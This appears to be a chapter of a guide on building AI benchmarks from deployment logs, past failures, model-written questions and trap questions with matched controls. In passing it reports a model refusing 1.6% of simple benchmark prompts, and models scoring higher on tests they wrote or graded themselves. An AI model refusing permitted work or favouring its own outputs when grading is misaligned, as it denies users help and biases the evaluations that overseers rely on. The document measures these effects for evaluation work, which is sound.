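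OpenAI estimates how often a new model will fail in use by replaying recent conversations and having the model write the last reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially between models, replay predicted the new rate better than the difficult prompts did. Replay can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A test builder can use replay to decide which causes of failure matter most, then write targeted items to get enough examples of each.

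Logs also contain private information. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removed identifying details automatically and published only aggregate findings. A public test set needs more protection, because an unusual story can identify someone even without a name. The safest approach is to write new questions that keep only the cause of the original error. The leap-day items, for example, need no wording from the customer's contract.

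Builders without their own logs can use public ones such as WildChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. OpenAI notes that such collections may underrepresent sensitive uses, and that the way people use AI has changed since those chats were shared. In its replay test, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

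### When a set records one model's old bugs

Questions mined from one model's errors may reflect only that model's weaknesses, and they can put that model at a disadvantage against models whose errors nobody mined. The failure patterns that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-4 also held for other models. Under automatic grading, the twelve other models scored between 8% and 32%, while GPT-4 scored 48%. But GPT-4 also wrote the questions, helped people write the answer key and graded the responses, all of which may have favoured it.

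Questions that target a weakness all models share may separate them poorly. On questions that required manipulating text, such as picking out letters in words, 11 of the 13 models scored below 3%. Questions that assumed something fictitious exists separated these models far better, with scores ranging from 0% to 66%.

Weaknesses also change as models improve. Huang and colleagues compared failures across generations of GPT and Mistral models and found that newer models' failures formed fewer, tighter clusters, some of them in niche subjects such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. Once an agent has learned to pass a task, Anthropic recommends moving that task to a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop signals that something has broken.

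A test builder can mine failures from several developers' models and run the resulting questions on all of them, so that the set doesn't just test one model's old bugs. Leap-day questions, for example, belong in a challenge set if some current models fail them and others don't, but in the regression suite if every current model solves them.

Even a varied set of past errors covers only the failures someone has noticed. In *Turning Fails into Features*, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) draw on the automation company Zapier's experience with user-built agents to warn that narrow tests can lead to a poor choice of model. *AlphaEval* (2026) takes its 94 tasks from the production requirements of seven companies rather than from past errors, so it can include tasks that no model has yet been seen to fail.

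## Having a model write the questions

A language model can write thousands of new questions for little money, including on subjects where nobody has reported a model failing. But many of the questions may be too easy, have wrong answer keys or repeat one another, so builders make the writing one step in a repeated cycle.

Suppose a company wants a new test about contracts. It first describes the topics, the answer formats and the kind of reasoning the questions should require. A writer model uses this description to produce questions with an answer key. A second model, or a program, solves each question without access to the key, and the company repairs or discards any question where the solution differs from the key. A panel of models then answers the remaining questions. If every model solves the questions about payment dates but only some solve those about renewal clauses, the company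 gives the writer model these results and asks for more questions on renewals, or for harder versions of the easy ones.

The solver catches a wrong answer key only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the writer. The panel shows which questions models fail, but broken questions also lower scores, so feedback that rewards low scores can push the writer towards broken questions.

### How AutoBencher searches for topics

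Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, state the aims of a test as a formula and search for the topic that scores highest. Their results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The formula is:

topic score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × spread

Difficulty is one minus the accuracy of the best model. Spread, which the paper calls separability, is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is high when the models rank differently on this topic than their scores on existing benchmarks would predict.

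Suppose four models score 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% on one topic. The difficulty is 0.40 and the spread is 0.10, which contribute 1.40 to the topic score. On a second topic, the models score 12%, 11%, 10% and 9%. The difficulty is 0.88 but the spread is only 0.01, so they contribute 0.98. If the two topics are equally novel, the first gets the higher topic score even though the second is much harder.

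The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, the writer, proposes five topics within a broad domain such as history.
2. A filter removes unimportant topics. For factual subjects, a topic's Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views.
3. The writer produces 50 questions with keys on each remaining topic.
4. A tested model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers them.
5. The writer receives all topics so far with their accuracies and proposes five more that should be harder. There are eight rounds.
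6. The formula, now applied to 17 models, picks the best topic, and the writer produces 300 to 500 questions on it.

One run of the search cost about $15. In step 3, the writer gets help that the tested models don't, which Li and colleagues call privileged information. For history, economics and science, this is a set of Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, the writer produces Python code with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer key. For other languages, it writes the questions in English and a translation system translates them.

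The articles made the questions much harder. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without them, the difficulty was 0.0 and the median model scored 95%. When it had the articles, the best model scored 68%.

The comparison with existing human-written benchmarks is less one-sided:

| Domain | Spread, existing | Spread, AutoBencher | Difficulty, existing | Difficulty, AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
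| History | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.103 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| Mathematics | 0.178 | 0.122 | 0.386 | 0.514 |
| Other languages | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.606 | 0.113 |

Difficulty rose in four domains, but spread rose by only about one percentage point in four domains and fell in mathematics. So the search was much better at finding hard topics than at finding topics that separate models. It also found topics on which models ranked unusually. On Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 in economics to 16, while the small open model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2.

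To check whether the topics themselves were hard, Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia to write questions on them. In economics, the crowdworkers' questions had a difficulty of 0.130, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4 Turbo's questions and 0.056 for the existing benchmark. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the topic and some from the way the model wrote its questions. In economics and science, the crowdworkers' easier questions spread the models' scores further apart.

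Human checkers found wrong answer keys in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions. For factual subjects, they judged whether the article supported the answer, but this check doesn't show that the question makes sense without the article. One published example asks what advantage Fordism brought to industrial production, and the key says it reduced the manpower needed. A model that reasonably answers "higher output" could be marked wrong.

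### Questions beyond the writer's own ability

Li and colleagues argue that a writer without privileged information can't produce questions harder than it can solve itself. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) start from a similar view in *Ask-E*. Anyone can write a question that every model fails, such as one that asks the model to guess a random number. But they argue that a writer has to understand the path to the solution to write a question that the stronger of two models can solve and the weaker can't.

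Models can also be tested on how well they write questions that separate two other models. The writer first puts four probing questions to two solver models and sees summaries of their answers. It then writes a mathematics question that exactly one of them should solve. Each of five writers had ten sessions with each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers, and the best writer succeeded in 44.9% of its sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on pairs of large models, which are close in ability and need a hard question to separate them.

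A single split between two models is weak evidence that a question separates them. Ask-E counts a split as a success whichever solver is right, and two equally good solvers that each have a 50% chance of answering correctly will split half the time by luck. A builder who uses this method should run both solvers several times on each question and check that the same one keeps winning.

A model can write questions it couldn't solve itself if it doesn't have to find the answer the way the solver does. Source documents, programs and working backwards from an answer all make this possible. To write a puzzle about nine people in a row, for example, the model can choose the seating first and then add clues that are true of it, so it knows a correct answer without solving the puzzle. The clues may also fit a different seating, but a program can try all 362,880 orders and confirm that only one works.

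Building a question backwards from its answer is riskier when no program can rule out other answers. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models wrote English questions for American schools. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the model wrote a complete passage and then removed one word. Other words might also fit the blank, and the answer key had to list them all. Five models wrote these questions under the same rules, and an automatic evaluator accepted between 82.8% and 96.7% of each model's questions. Two frontier models reached at least 98% on multiple-choice questions, where the writer controls all the options. Rules that kept wrong words out of the fill-in-the-blank key also made it miss correct ones.

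A model can also write questions from existing material. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), five models scored 80% to 100% on samples from existing sources, and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on items generated from them. The gaps between pairs of models grew by 2.9 to 27.3 points, and human reviewers judged 98.2% of the items correct. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) generates questions from guidelines written by experts. These questions clearly separated the strongest model from the weakest on 35 of 36 recommended teaching practices, but only 33 of 55 dietary ones.

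The model writing the questions loses its advantage if the tested model gets the same help. A model with web search can find the Wikipedia article behind a question, and a model that can run code can easily do a long calculation. The builder therefore has to decide which tools the tested models may use before choosing what to give the writer.

### Writing for discrimination

*IDGen* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) rewrites existing questions to separate models better, rather than searching for topics. Tencent's Hunyuan model rewrites the questions using strategies such as forbidding certain words in the answer or adding a variable to a mathematics problem. Hunyuan and a second model then check mathematics questions step by step for contradictions, such as a box that would have to contain 7.5 yellow balls.

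Experts scored five models' answers. The discrimination index is the average score of the better half of the models minus that of the worse half, divided by the maximum score. It was 0.061 for 175 public questions and 0.137 after rewriting. It reached 0.204 when the rewriting started from harder questions, and this last increase was nearly half of the total gain.

The index is flawed because it sorts the models into halves separately for each question. With six models, a question gets the maximum value of 1 whether the three strongest pass it or any other three do. The index can never be negative, so it can't reveal questions that weaker models solve and stronger ones fail, but a question's correlation with the rest of the test can.

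*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an ACL conference paper, presents BenchMaker, a general-purpose system for writing test questions, along with ten criteria for judging such systems. The criteria include correct answer keys, variety, accurate difficulty labels, cost, and agreement with a human-written benchmark on the same subject. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions for about half a cent each, and 21 models answered them.

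When GPT-4o mini wrote mathematics questions from a plain instruction alone, the models' scores on them had a correlation of 0.654 with their scores on MATH. With the full method, the correlation was 0.931, and the correlation with MMLU-Pro for language understanding questions was 0.969. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the panel ranged from small models such as phi-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and even a crude test would put such different models in roughly the right order.

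BenchMaker's results also show that wrong answer keys can make a test look harder than it is. On an early version of the mathematics test, the panel failed 54.8% of the hardest questions. Yuan and colleagues then added two checks. First, the model writing the questions reviewed each step of its work. Second, it answered its own question several times and reconsidered the key if its most common answer differed. The failure rate dropped to 43.4%, while the test's correlation with MATH improved from 0.780 to 0.851.

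They then made the questions harder still by showing the writing model its hardest questions so far and suggesting ways to go further. The failure rate rose to 65.0%, but the score for correct keys fell from 0.987 to 0.922, so some of the new difficulty may again come from wrong keys. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that models are poor judges of difficulty and that GPT 5.4 tends to underestimate it. BenchMaker therefore picks the hardest questions by how often the writing model itself fails them, which can also favour questions with wrong keys.

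Automatic checks don't remove all of these errors. In a manual check of 80 finished questions, six had a wrong answer key or confusing wording, and a judge model flagged only three of the six. In the school-question study, the automatic evaluator accepted 97.8% of 9,074 questions, but its decisions agreed only weakly with those of three other judge models.

### Which models write good tests

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models on test writing in *BenchBench*. They started from four benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know and believe). They extracted a domain card from each, a structured summary of its topics, typical terms, example questions, language and use of images. The versions in English and Chinese, and with and without images, gave nine sets.

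Each writer had to meet quotas for topics, question formats and five levels of difficulty, from simple recall to long reasoning. About a quarter of the questions had to be adversarial, meaning they targeted likely mistakes but remained precise. After each batch, a program counted the questions still missing from each quota and requested them.

Six models wrote questions for all nine sets, and ten models answered them. The English computer science set had two more writers and two more answerers. The writers produced 16,669 questions in total. Format checks and a judge model removed 1,776 as broken, leaving 14,893. Programs scored about 78% of the answers to these, and a judge model scored the rest.

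The checks removed 4% of the questions at the easiest level and 20% at the hardest. They removed 8% of the standard questions and 19% of the adversarial ones. Builders who ask a model for hard questions can expect to lose more of them, because the questions are broken or because the judge wrongly rejects them.

| Writer | Removed as broken | Average discrimination | Questions with negative discrimination | Average share of models correct |
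|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

Zheng and colleagues report that writers with more broken questions wrote tests that separated models less well, with a correlation of about −0.62. They suggest that many questions that look hard are ambiguous or wrong. This is plausible, and BenchMaker's results support it, but six writers are too few to establish it. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to +0.38, which includes zero.

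The result also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which has the fewest broken questions and the highest discrimination. Without it, the correlation is only −0.15. The pattern may be real, but it doesn't hold in every test set. The correlation is about −0.55 for the six writers of the Chinese computer science set and of a medical set with images, but 0.04 for the eight writers of the English computer science set.

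Skill at writing tests was only moderately related to skill at answering them, with a rank correlation of 0.37. At most eight models did both, and with eight the correlation would need to be about 0.74 to pass the same significance test. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one, so a builder has no good reason to assume that the highest-scoring model will write the best questions.

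The best model for writing questions varies by domain and language. Qwen3-Next ranks last in the overall table, but its questions had the highest discrimination on the Chinese computer science set, at 0.434. The checks removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's questions on English computer science and 23.9% on the Chinese version. A small trial in the target domain and language is a better guide to choosing a model than the overall table.

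The "removed as broken" column reflects automatic checks, and people didn't always agree with them. Two people reviewed a sample of questions from all six writers, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 (3.4%). They found none in the 22 questions by Doubao, although the checks had removed 12.6% of Doubao's questions overall. The sample has too few questions per writer to confirm or overturn the automatic figures.

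The questions were also rather easy. The panel solved 81% to 86% of each writer's questions, although most of its members were lighter models from 2025 told to answer without showing any reasoning. Stronger current models would probably get nearly all of them right. The quotas controlled which difficulty labels the writers used, but couldn't ensure that the questions were as hard as labeled.

### Favouring the writer's own family

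A model may do unusually well on questions it wrote itself. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven models. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, to adjust for how hard each test was. On average, this ratio was higher on the model's own test than on a human-written benchmark, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 60% in mathematics, a difference of 0.103 adds about 6 percentage points to the model's score on its own test.

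Most of the bias came from wrong answer keys. When a model misunderstands a question while writing the key, it tends to misunderstand it again while taking the test, so its wrong answer matches the wrong key. To isolate the effect of wrong keys, the researchers kept the human-written questions and replaced only the keys with the model's own. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the measured effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics and the writing style accounted for the rest.

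The number of wrong answer keys a builder can tolerate depends on whether the model that wrote the questions is also being tested. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* proves that wrong keys don't bias the comparison of two models, but the proof assumes that both are equally likely to match a wrong key. Suppose 50 keys in a 1,000-question test are wrong, and the model that wrote the questions matches 30 of them while another model matches 5. If both models solve 80% of the other 950 questions, the writer scores 79.0% and the other model 76.5%, a 2.5-point gap that comes entirely from the wrong keys.

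Silencer reduces the bias by having several models write the questions. The models exchange possible topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. The method then gives more weight to models whose tests agree with the combined result. The correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833 on average. Several models can still make the same mistake, and the weighting would then favour those that share it.

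A simpler check is to change the model that writes the questions and see whether the ranking changes. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the question writer in AutoBencher, the GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order. Claude 3 Opus had already ranked above GPT-4 Turbo on questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote. These results suggest that the choice of writer doesn't bias the order, though it could still bias the gaps between scores.

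A model's raw score on its own questions can reflect their difficulty as well as any bias for or against itself. On BenchBench's English computer science set, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on others, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower. Difficulty may explain part of Claude's gap, because the whole panel scored about 3 points lower on Claude's questions than on the other writers'. A fair comparison has to adjust for difficulty, as Silencer does.

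Bias can also enter through grading. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes between the advantage a model gets by writing the test and the advantage it gets by judging the answers. A model that does both may benefit twice, so the model that writes the questions shouldn't also grade open-ended answers.

### Repetitive questions

Without guidance, a model tends to write the same few kinds of question with different names and numbers. This repetition makes a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a 500-question test consists of 100 groups of five near-copies, and each model answers all five questions in a group correctly or all five incorrectly. The test then provides no more information than 100 questions would, and at a score of 50% the standard error is 5.0 percentage points rather than the 2.2 expected from 500 independent questions.

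Feedback can make the repetition worse, because a model that is shown its hardest questions as examples tends to imitate them. BenchMaker counters this by giving the model a random combination of attributes, such as a topic and a setting, for each question. The model also drafts five candidates, and the one whose wording differs most from the examples goes into the test.

However, differently worded questions may still test the same thing. In BenchMaker's mathematics test, these measures raised word variety from 7.1 to 8.6 on an entropy scale, but the average share of models whose results differed between two questions stayed at about 37%. A builder can look for near-copies by finding pairs of questions on the same topic that exactly the same models in the panel pass and fail, then reading both and perhaps keeping only one. With a small panel, or with questions that nearly every model passes,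 many such matches will be coincidences.

A search for the best topic can also make a test too narrow. AutoBencher may end with several hundred questions on Fordism, which reveal a gap in one model's knowledge but are a poor measure of knowledge of economics as a whole. For a broader test, a builder can combine many topics from the search and set a quota for each, as BenchBench does.

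## Writing trap questions that are fair

The lure is the feature of a trap question that leads models toward the wrong answer. Vague wording can also make models fail, so test builders need a standard for telling a fair trap from a bad question.

A fair trap question has exactly one defensible answer. Its builder can name in advance the faulty habit the question targets and the wrong answer that habit produces. The question also has a matched control, a question of similar length that requires the same skill but lacks the lure.

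In a well-known puzzle, a patch of lilies doubles in area every day and covers a lake after 48 days, so it covers half the lake after 47. A builder can change the puzzle so that the patch starts from nothing and grows by the same area each day. The right answer is then 24 days, and a model that recites the familiar solution will answer 47. The control question is about a road crew that lays the same length of road each day and finishes after 48 days. Half the road is also done after 24 days, but there is no famous version of this question with a different answer.

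*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) describes 20 kinds of trap and names the faulty habit behind each. In one question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must say whether the owner should walk or sail there. The faulty habit is to recommend walking for any short distance, which is wrong here because the boat has to get to the dock. But *BrainBench* has no matched controls and no human baseline. All eight models failed the same three of the 100 questions on every attempt, and without controls it is hard to tell whether the models share a weakness or the questions are flawed.

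### Reading the trap and the control together

A model that passes the control but fails the trap has the skill and followed the lure. If it fails both, it probably lacks the skill, and its trap result is not evidence about the lure. Passing only the trap is usually luck, but if many models do so, the control may be broken or harder than intended.

Suppose two models answer 100 pairs:

| Result on a pair | Model A | Model B |
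|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 58 | 56 |
| Passes only the control | 32 | 8 |
| Passes only the trap | 2 | 4 |
| Fails both | 8 | 32 |

Both models solve 60 of 100 traps, but model A solves 90 of 100 controls and model B only 64. The lure lowers A's score by 30 percentage points and B's by only 4.

The noise in this difference depends mainly on the pairs where the two results disagree. With n pairs, of which b pass only the control and c pass only the trap, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. This gives 5.0 points for A and 3.4 for B, so A's 30-point difference is clearly more than chance, but B's 4-point difference could be chance. Improving A therefore means making it follow the lure less often, while improving B means raising its underlying skill.

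The wrong answers are a further check on whether the lure caused the failure. If model A answers 47 to the lily question, the lure explains the failure, but if it answers 12, something else went wrong.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, a 2025 paper, shows both patterns in one data set. It tests models on plausible and implausible versions of sentences with nested clauses. Everyday knowledge helps with the plausible versions but misleads with the implausible ones. On easy questions at the second complexity level, Claude without extended thinking scored 88.4% on plausible sentences and 81.8% on implausible ones, so the lure lowered its score by 6.6 points. On hard questions at the sixth level, it scored 18.0% and 15.6%, and the main problem was sentence structure. Extended thinking raised both hard-question scores to about 60%.

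### Familiar puzzles with one decisive change

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 riddles and removes the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

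Nine models, all without extended reasoning, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Of the models' failures on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

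The original riddle is a weak control because it requires a different skill, and a model can pass it from memory. Asking directly which day comes three days after Friday would be a better control. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes another way to separate familiarity from skill. It sets logic puzzles in three famous stories, such as the Muddy Children, and in four new ones, such as a safety inspection.

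Altered riddles can also break the rule of one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per question, but some altered riddles also had a valid inventive answer. They accepted these answers in their main analysis, and the gap between the original and altered riddles appeared whether or not these answers counted as correct.

### Irrelevant numbers

An example of a trap question is "A clinic has 14 appointments in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and 3 of the afternoon appointments are with new patients. How many appointments does it have in total?" The answer is 23, but a model that uses every number may subtract the 3 and answer 20. In the control version, the 3 appears in a neutral sentence, such as "The clinic is on floor 3."

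The best-known test of this habit comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A variant called GSM-NoOp adds a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are rather small. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

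| Model | Templates | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The templates alone also lowered most models' scores relative to the original problems, though Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this smaller drop is not significant under a different statistical test. The drops in the table are far larger, but the added statement also made the problems longer, and GSM-NoOp had no control for length.

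*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp, whose data had never been released, and added a matching set with neutral statements of the same length containing the same numbers. It traced the failures inside Llama 3.3 70B to the stage where the model selects which operations to perform. Adjusting a small group of the model's components at that stage fixed about half of the failures. This supports the idea that the irrelevant statement leads the model to select the wrong calculation, rather than merely making it more prone to errors in general.

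Newer small models still have the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) adds irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bangla, and models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points. Numbers about something closely related to the subject of the question caused the most errors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, paid much more attention to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

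The strongest models are harder to catch this way. Humanity's First Exam groups easy prompts into families of four, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered every prompt correctly in all four attempts in 98.3% of the mathematical and algorithmic families. These families contain few irrelevant numbers, so the result is only indirect evidence that a kiwi question would no longer separate the best models.

The result also depends on how long a model may reason. Kelly and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the same families fell from 97.5% at high effort to 55.1% at low effort. A builder should therefore fix the effort setting before comparing models on traps.

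### False premises

Suppose a contract sets a €200 fee for late payment and no fee for early termination. A user asks how high the termination fee is. The right answer is that the contract doesn't set one, and a model that accepts the premise will probably answer €200. The control question is how high the late-payment fee is.

The scoring rule has to state what counts as noticing the false premise. A model might answer "€200, although this fee is for late payment", and graders could disagree about whether that is correct. People accept false premises too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

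More capable models aren't always better at false-premise traps. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol second of 38 models on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 59th of 158 on Bullshit Benchmark, which measures how often a model detects nonsense. Its detection rate there was 27.3%. One model doesn't establish a pattern, but a builder should report false-premise traps separately until it's clear how scores on them relate to scores on the rest of the test.

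### Wrong options built from common mistakes

In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options can serve as lures. Suppose a price of €80 rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. The right answer is €75. A model that treats the two changes as cancelling out will choose €80, one that leaves out the rise €60, and one that leaves out the fall €100, so the chosen option shows which mistake the model made. The control has the same question with arbitrary wrong options, such as €67, €83 and €91.

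Giving each question more answer options reduces lucky guesses. MMLU has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options but only 10% of the time with ten. If two models are one unit of ability apart and the questions' difficulty is midway between their abilities, going from four options to ten reduces the number of questions needed to distinguish them from about 50 to about 37.

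That gain requires wrong options that are plausible to models. If a model can immediately rule out six of the ten options, its chance of guessing right is back to 25%. Each added option also increases the risk that a second answer is defensible.

### A rule with a rare exception

The notice-period question belongs here. The leap day in 2028 is the exception, and the same question about 2027 is the control.

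A model could pass every such item by adding a day to February in each year divisible by four. That shortcut fails for 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Thirty days before 1 March 2100 is 30 January, but a model using the shortcut will answer 31 January. A few items of this type show whether the model applies the full rule. Few contracts end in 2100, so most items should use exceptions that matter more to the test's users.

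### How people do on traps

A trap that careful people fail may be unfair, so builders often measure a human baseline. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with misleading details. Its website lists a human average of 83.7% from nine people. The site's earlier claim that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records the leaderboard of 8 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

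The human figure is too imprecise to show when models overtook people. Nine participants answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. Even if the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the true human average could plausibly lie between 79% and 89%. All three models' scores fall in that range. They are also too close together for about 200 questions to rank the models reliably.

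Kelly and colleagues used human answers to select questions. Four people attempted the first prompt of each of 315 families, and the researchers dropped the 64 families where fewer than three of them succeeded. An audit then removed another 115, mostly for ambiguity, wrong keys or variants that changed the task. Together, the two checks removed more than half of these simple-looking questions. People answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

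Human success is a poor guide to how hard a trap will be for models. Among the prompts that were kept, models solved 89% of those that all four people had solved and 93% of those that one person had missed. The image questions were the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

### Requiring every variant to be right

A model may pass one version of a trap by luck, or because it has seen that version before. Builders can therefore write several variants and give credit only if the model solves all of them. This rule widens the gaps between high-scoring models, just as requiring several correct attempts does. If errors are independent, success rates of 97% and 99% on single questions become about 89% and 96% on sets of four variants.

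For weaker models, the rule narrows the gap instead. Success rates of 40% and 50% on single questions become 2.6% and 6.3% on families of four, which shrinks a 10-point gap to less than 4 points. The rule widens small gaps only when the models solve more than about 63% of single questions.

Humanity's First Exam uses a stricter version, in which a model has to solve all four prompts in a family on four attempts each, giving 16 right answers in total. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. If all 16 answers were independent, their single-attempt scores would imply an average of about 60%. The actual average is higher because a model that solves a prompt once will usually solve it again.

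For the best models, requiring correct answers on several variants of a question lowers scores more than requiring them on repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.8% of prompts on single attempts and 97.5% on all four repeated attempts. Requiring it to solve all four variants as well lowered its score to 92.4%. A builder with a limited budget should therefore add new variants before paying for many reruns of the old ones.

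The strict score also separated some models better. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single attempts, or about 1.9 standard errors if their results are treated as independent. On full families, it led by 11.9 points, or about 3.0 standard errors. The arithmetic of stricter scoring alone would produce a smaller increase. The gap grew more than that partly because Gemini's failures affected more prompts.

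Strict scoring magnifies other problems too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which alone reduced its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A single odd variant can also make most models fail a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few failures. Human reviewers had approved that variant, but a result like this is a good reason to review it again.

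In 73% of wrong answers on this benchmark, the model misread an image, for example by miscounting objects. Only 8% came from falling for a trap, either by solving the familiar version of a puzzle or by accepting a false premise.

### Do traps measure capability?

Some trap questions measure attention to wording rather than capability. In one GSM-NoOp problem, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The donations don't affect the answer in the key, but a helpful person might reasonably assume that the buyer mentioned them for a reason.

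The objection is weaker when the lure occurs in real work. A lawyer who overlooks an unusual clause has made a serious mistake, even if the rest of the contract is standard. Matched controls also help, because they show how much of a low score the lure caused.

A trap that depends on a quirk of phrasing should stop working when someone rewords or translates it. When Tang translated the *BrainBench* questions into Chinese, the models' average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the failures were not specific to English wording.

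A builder can also warn the model that some questions contain irrelevant details. If the model then does as well on the trap questions as on the controls, it can ignore those details but doesn't do so by default. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models more help than a warning by putting eight worked examples with irrelevant statements before each question, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

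### When stronger models do worse

Inverse scaling means that larger or more capable models do worse on a task. It can happen with traps because a weak model may not know the puzzle that misleads a stronger one. If only the three weakest of six models pass a trap, its discrimination is strongly negative. Including this trap in the total score would narrow the gap between the strong and weak models.

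The riddle study supports this explanation, since memorising a riddle made models less likely to solve its altered version. Extended thinking can also hurt. In *BrainBench*, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on everyday physics questions by 26.7 points, though that is a difference of only four of the category's 15 answers.

But stronger models often resist lures better. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o mini. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy and the smallest drop on altered riddles. Some traps may catch mainly mid-level models, because weak ones don't know the puzzle and the strongest ones notice the change. Standard item response models can't describe such traps, because they assume the chance of success always rises with ability.

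Negative discrimination can also mean that the answer key is wrong. The builder can check by reading the strong models' answers. If they match the predicted wrong answer and the key still looks correct on rereading, the lure is working. If the strong models agree on a different, defensible answer, the key or the question needs repair.

A sound trap with negative discrimination shouldn't count towards a general ability score. It is still worth keeping, because users of strong models need to know about the weakness. The builder can report the difference between control and trap scores as a separate result.

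### Traps wear out

Trap questions become less effective as developers and models learn about them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025, the benchmark listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and less than a year later the best score was 86.6%. The scores alone can't show whether models became better at everyday reasoning or developers trained them on similar trick questions.

New traps that target the same habit can help distinguish these explanations. If a model passes the published lily question but wrongly answers 47 when the same trap appears in a new story, it has probably learned the question rather than the skill. The builder should also include some famous puzzles in their original form, because a model trained to expect altered riddles may assume a change that isn't there and answer 24 even when the lilies double every day.

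Keeping questions private slows this process. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and withheld the rest. A builder can also publish the faulty habit and a few examples while keeping the templates that generate new items private. Developers can then train models to avoid the habit, which is a real improvement if it carries over to new questions.

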